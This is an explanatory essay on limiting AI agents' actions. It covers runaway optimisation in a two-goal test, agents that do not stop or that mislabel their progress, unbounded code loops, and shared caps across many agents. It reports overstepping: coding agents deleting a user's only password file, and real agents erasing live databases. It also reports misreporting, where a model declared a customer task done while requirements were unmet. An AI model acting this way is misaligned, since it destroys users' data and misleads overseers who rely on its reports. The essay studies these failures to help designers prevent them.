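In the task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split between the two goals. It then moved units to the first goal, mostly one at a time, until that goal got all ten at step 11. The final totals were 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. A failure like this may lower the score only slightly. If each goal's reward were the square root of its total, for example, the run would score 45.2, against 49.6 for an even split. An evaluator who saw only the score might not notice that the second goal had received nothing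 for 90 steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how many runs failed. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages hide the pattern. If another run had favoured the second goal just as strongly, the average would be 615 units for each goal, which looks balanced. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Without that count, "often" could mean three runs in ten or nine in ten.

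The post also softens the paper's claim that the models neglected one target while overshooting the other, saying this happened only sometimes. In the most extreme run, the first level stayed within ten units of its target at every step shown in the paper.

### Appetite or habit

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that language models are still biased towards maximising a single thing without limit, even though they look more balanced. They also offer a simpler explanation, which they call self-imitation. A language model continues the text in front of it, and in a long task much of that text is its own earlier replies, so if it has answered 15, 20 and 25, the obvious next number is 30.

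Self-imitation fits the most extreme run better than maximisation does. The supply was unlimited, so an agent that wanted to consume as much as possible would have named an enormous number immediately. An agent that wanted the highest reward would have stopped, because the reward fell as the level moved away from its target. The agent in this run instead added five units at a time. The runs that settled on the same reply at every step also look like habit.

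Researchers could test this by replacing the model's past replies with sensible ones partway through a bad run. If the model then recovered, it had probably been copying its earlier replies. An agent needs a record of its actions to count them, but that record would also give it a pattern to copy. A separate program could instead keep the count and show the agent only the total.

The tasks were also very artificial. The models had no tools, nobody could complain to them, and every prompt included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards". The record of the task still fit in the models' context windows, so a lack of room can't explain the failures. As of October 2026 there was no known repeat of these tests on newer models, which might do much better.

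### Telling when a task is over

Recent studies of newer agents examine a related skill, recognising that a task is finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as continuing to reason or use tools after the final answer, and the opposite mistake, "premature termination", as stopping before meeting the conditions for finishing.

Many programs that run agents use the model's own signals to help determine whether to continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested the accuracy of such signals in simulated customer-service tasks. They told each model to end every message with a label for its current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or finished. A program determined the correct label from the state of the simulated system, but accepted either of the first two labels until the model had acted. The table gives the share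 of correct labels in the telecom tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

(For the last two models, the researchers first removed formatting that had hidden labels from the checking program.)

Five models did worst partway through a task. When they gave a wrong label at that stage, the label usually described a point before they had acted. A program that relied on such a label could make the agent repeat an action, such as refunding a customer.

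GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a different weakness. They usually labelled the stage correctly partway through a task, but did so only 48% to 64% of the time once it was finished, and all their wrong labels at that point named an earlier stage. This is limited evidence that they fail to stop, because a model can label a task unfinished without doing any more work on it. Some of the errors came from tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, where it could be reasonable not to label the problem solved.

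Wang and colleagues also built scripted tasks to check whether a model kept quiet when no report was due. Most of the models sent another report after the work was done, in 90% to 100% of cases. An extra status report does little harm, but it is the same kind of mistake as an unnecessary reminder.

Agents also stop too early. In one run, a customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The model declared the task done when the customer had only 27.5, and the program ended the run. Wang and colleagues conclude that a program shouldn't rely on the model's reports alone.

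*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) offers one alternative, in which the agent proposes to stop and submits evidence. A separate program checks that evidence against the task's requirements and a record that the agent can't alter. If any check fails, the agent has to continue. This guards against stopping too early but could make agents more likely to run too long. If a faulty sensor made one check impossible to pass, the agent would keep trying indefinitely, so the designer would also need to limit the number of attempts.

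### Loops that only the model can end

Some agents can keep running because they have no effective limit. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches the code of agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps indefinitely. Across 6,549 projects, it reported 74 possible cases. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model's output included a request for another web search. Each round cost more than the last because the record grew longer. The loop ended only if the model produced an output without a search request.

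About 0.7% of the projects were affected, but this doesn't measure how often agents fail to stop. The tool analyses code without monitoring agents as they run, so it finds places where an agent could loop, whether or not one ever has. It also misses agents that keep working without making progress when their code looks sound.

The popular toolkits for building agents already offer limits on turns or repetitions. Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave these limits out, set them badly or put them where they don't cover the whole loop. Suppose two agents can each take ten turns before handing the task over, and each handover resets the count. They could pass the task back and forth forever without either exceeding its limit.

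### One deletion too many

An agent can acceptably send one reminder but not forty, whereas deleting a file without permission is wrong the first time. Henry and colleagues would give such an act a limit of zero, but the agent still has to recognise which acts have that limit.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied this second kind of failure in about 7,500 runs of four programming agents on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the password file. A limit of two deletions would not have protected it, because it could have been one of the two.

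The rate of such overreach depended heavily on the surrounding software. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1%, in a product that asks before continuing, to 27.7%, in a more permissive one. The rate also depended on the wording of the request. In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement.

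Similarly, in the potato tests, telling the models that it was beneficial to balance their two goals improved their performance considerably, though one GPT-4o mini run still gave everything to a single goal from step 6 onwards. Stating a limit takes very little effort, so designers should do it even if they expect the agent to infer the limit.

Agents have also done damage outside tests by overreaching. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a service called PocketOS and the backup stored beside it. These cases don't show whether the same agents would send too many reminders, and an agent that passed a test of reminders could still delete the passwords.

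### What counts as the same act

A program can enforce a limit only if it can tell which acts to count together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common method for detecting loops. The program turns each action, including its exact details, into a short code called a hash. It detects a loop if two actions at steps *i* and *j* have the same hash and are close enough together:

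hash(action*ᵢ*) = hash(action*ⱼ*) and *j* − *i* ≤ W,

where W is the number of steps the program looks back.

This rule catches an agent that keeps making an identical request. It misses an agent that sends forty reminders with slightly different wording, since each has a different hash. It also misses identical reminders that are far enough apart. With W at 10, an agent could send the same message every 11 steps and so send it forty times in 430 steps. The rule would also flag an agent that has a good reason to check the same web page twice.

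Broader categories are harder to evade by accident. If an assistant may send five reminders each by email, text message, calendar and phone, it could send a patient twenty reminders about one appointment without exceeding any limit. A single limit on messages to the patient would prevent this, but a note about a changed address would then count as much as a fifth reminder. The designer could combine the two approaches by allowing at most two messages about one appointment and at most ten messages of any kind to one person each day.

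The effect of a limit also depends on what the program counts. An email to a list of 300 people is one act by the agent, but it interrupts 300 people, so a limit meant to protect people's attention should count recipients.

### Twelve emails from each of a thousand agents

Suppose a town's planning office can deal with 120 emails a day, and a designer allows each AI agent to send it at most 12 a day. This limit works for ten agents, but 1,000 agents could send 12,000 emails a day without any of them exceeding it.

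Counting per user helps if one person runs several agents, but not if many people write to the same office. The table assumes 1,000 users with three agents each.

| Limit per day | Emails the office could receive |
|---|---|
| 12 from each agent | 36,000 |
| 12 from each user | 12,000 |
| 120 to the inbox, from all senders together | 120 |

Making the individual limit smaller would not work well. If 1,000 agents shared 120 emails a day equally, each could send about one every eight days. Most agents would have nothing to send on most days, while one with an urgent question might have to wait a week. A shared count lets that agent use capacity that the others don't need.

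Adding up the errors of separate agents can also hide the size of the problem. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* warns that one large discrepancy may look small if a system splits it among many individuals. Suppose 1,000 agents each send one email more than their target to the same inbox, and the penalty is the square of the excess. Each agent's penalty is 1, for a total of 1,000. But the inbox is 1,000 emails over its own target, which gives a penalty of 1,000,000 under the same formula. Pihlakas suggests measuring harm at several levels, from the individual to the community and the world, but notes that combining these measures badly could bring back the same error.

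Researchers who study groups of agents face this choice of level too. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim, a simulation in which several language models draw on a shared resource each month. One of its measures is the percentage of actions in which an agent takes more than a sustainable amount. This threshold has to be each agent's share, because if five agents each stayed just below a threshold meant for the whole group, they would together take almost five times the sustainable amount and the measure would show no overuse.

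### Sharing out the allowance

The same reasoning applies to helpers that an agent creates, which should draw on its budget. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats a network of agents as having run out of resources when

Σ Cost(agent) > Budget,

where the sum covers every agent in the network. It recommends that agents see how much they have left, so that they can switch to cheaper ways of reasoning. For a shared inbox this could backfire. An agent that saw only three places left might save its email for something important, or might send it immediately before another agent took the place.

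A shared count also has to handle agents that act at the same time. Suppose the inbox has received 119 emails and 1,000 agents check the count in the same second. Each sees one free place and sends its email, so the inbox ends the day with 1,119. To prevent this, the program that keeps the count has to reserve a place for an agent before letting it send an email.

If demand exceeds supply, someone also has to decide who goes first. In the simulation in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), language models store electricity in a common reserve and draw on it at night. When the reserve can't meet every request, each agent gets a share in proportion to what it asked for. Using that rule for the inbox would reward exaggeration. Under a shared limit of 120 emails, ten agents that each asked to send 24 would be allowed 12 each. But if one of them asked for 240, it would be allowed about 63 and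 the others about 6 each. Adding a limit for each agent would reduce the gain from exaggerating.

Copies of one model are especially likely to act together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of emailing an office in any minute. If they decide independently, the office gets about ten emails a minute and hardly ever more than 20. If they are copies that all respond to the same announcement in the same way, the office could get none for 99 minutes and then 1,000 in one. The average is the same, but testing one copy would not show that the surge could happen.

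### Which approach can keep a shared count

Outside controls handle a shared limit best, because the office's mail server can count every email regardless of who sent it. The server can enforce the limit even if the agents come from different companies and have no information about each other. It is worse at telling an urgent email from a trivial one.

A set point can also work for a group if every agent can see the state of the inbox. An agent that aims to keep the inbox to at most 120 emails a day will hold back when others have already sent that many, and it doesn't need to know who sent them. But agents that all check at once will still overshoot unless something coordinates them.

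A dose-response curve describes one person's feelings, so it suits a limit for each recipient. But in the procedure Henry and colleagues propose, an agent simulates only its own behaviour. If 1,000 agents each email the same clerk, each will treat its message as the clerk's first of the day. The agents would need a shared record of the messages the clerk has already received.

Most limits on optimisation apply to each agent separately. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 causes at most ten times a clerk's ordinary harm, but if 1,000 such agents replace ten clerks, the total harm could be a thousand times what the clerks caused. An impact penalty also fails to limit the total, because one more email hardly changes what any agent can achieve.

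An agent that has learned human values should be best at respecting one user's preferences and at recognising a reworded reminder as the same act. It could also help limit the total number of emails its copies send, without communicating with them. If 1,000 copies each had one email to send and each sent it with a probability of 0.12, the office would get about 120 emails, usually between 100 and 140. But each copy would have to know how many copies there were, and it would be as likely to drop an urgent email as a trivial one unless it also judged their importance.

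Some harms build up even though no individual user receives too much of anything. If navigation assistants from several companies each send drivers down the same quiet street, the residents could get 2,000 cars even though each driver received only one reasonable suggestion. No single company's records would show all the traffic, so the council would have to count the cars itself.
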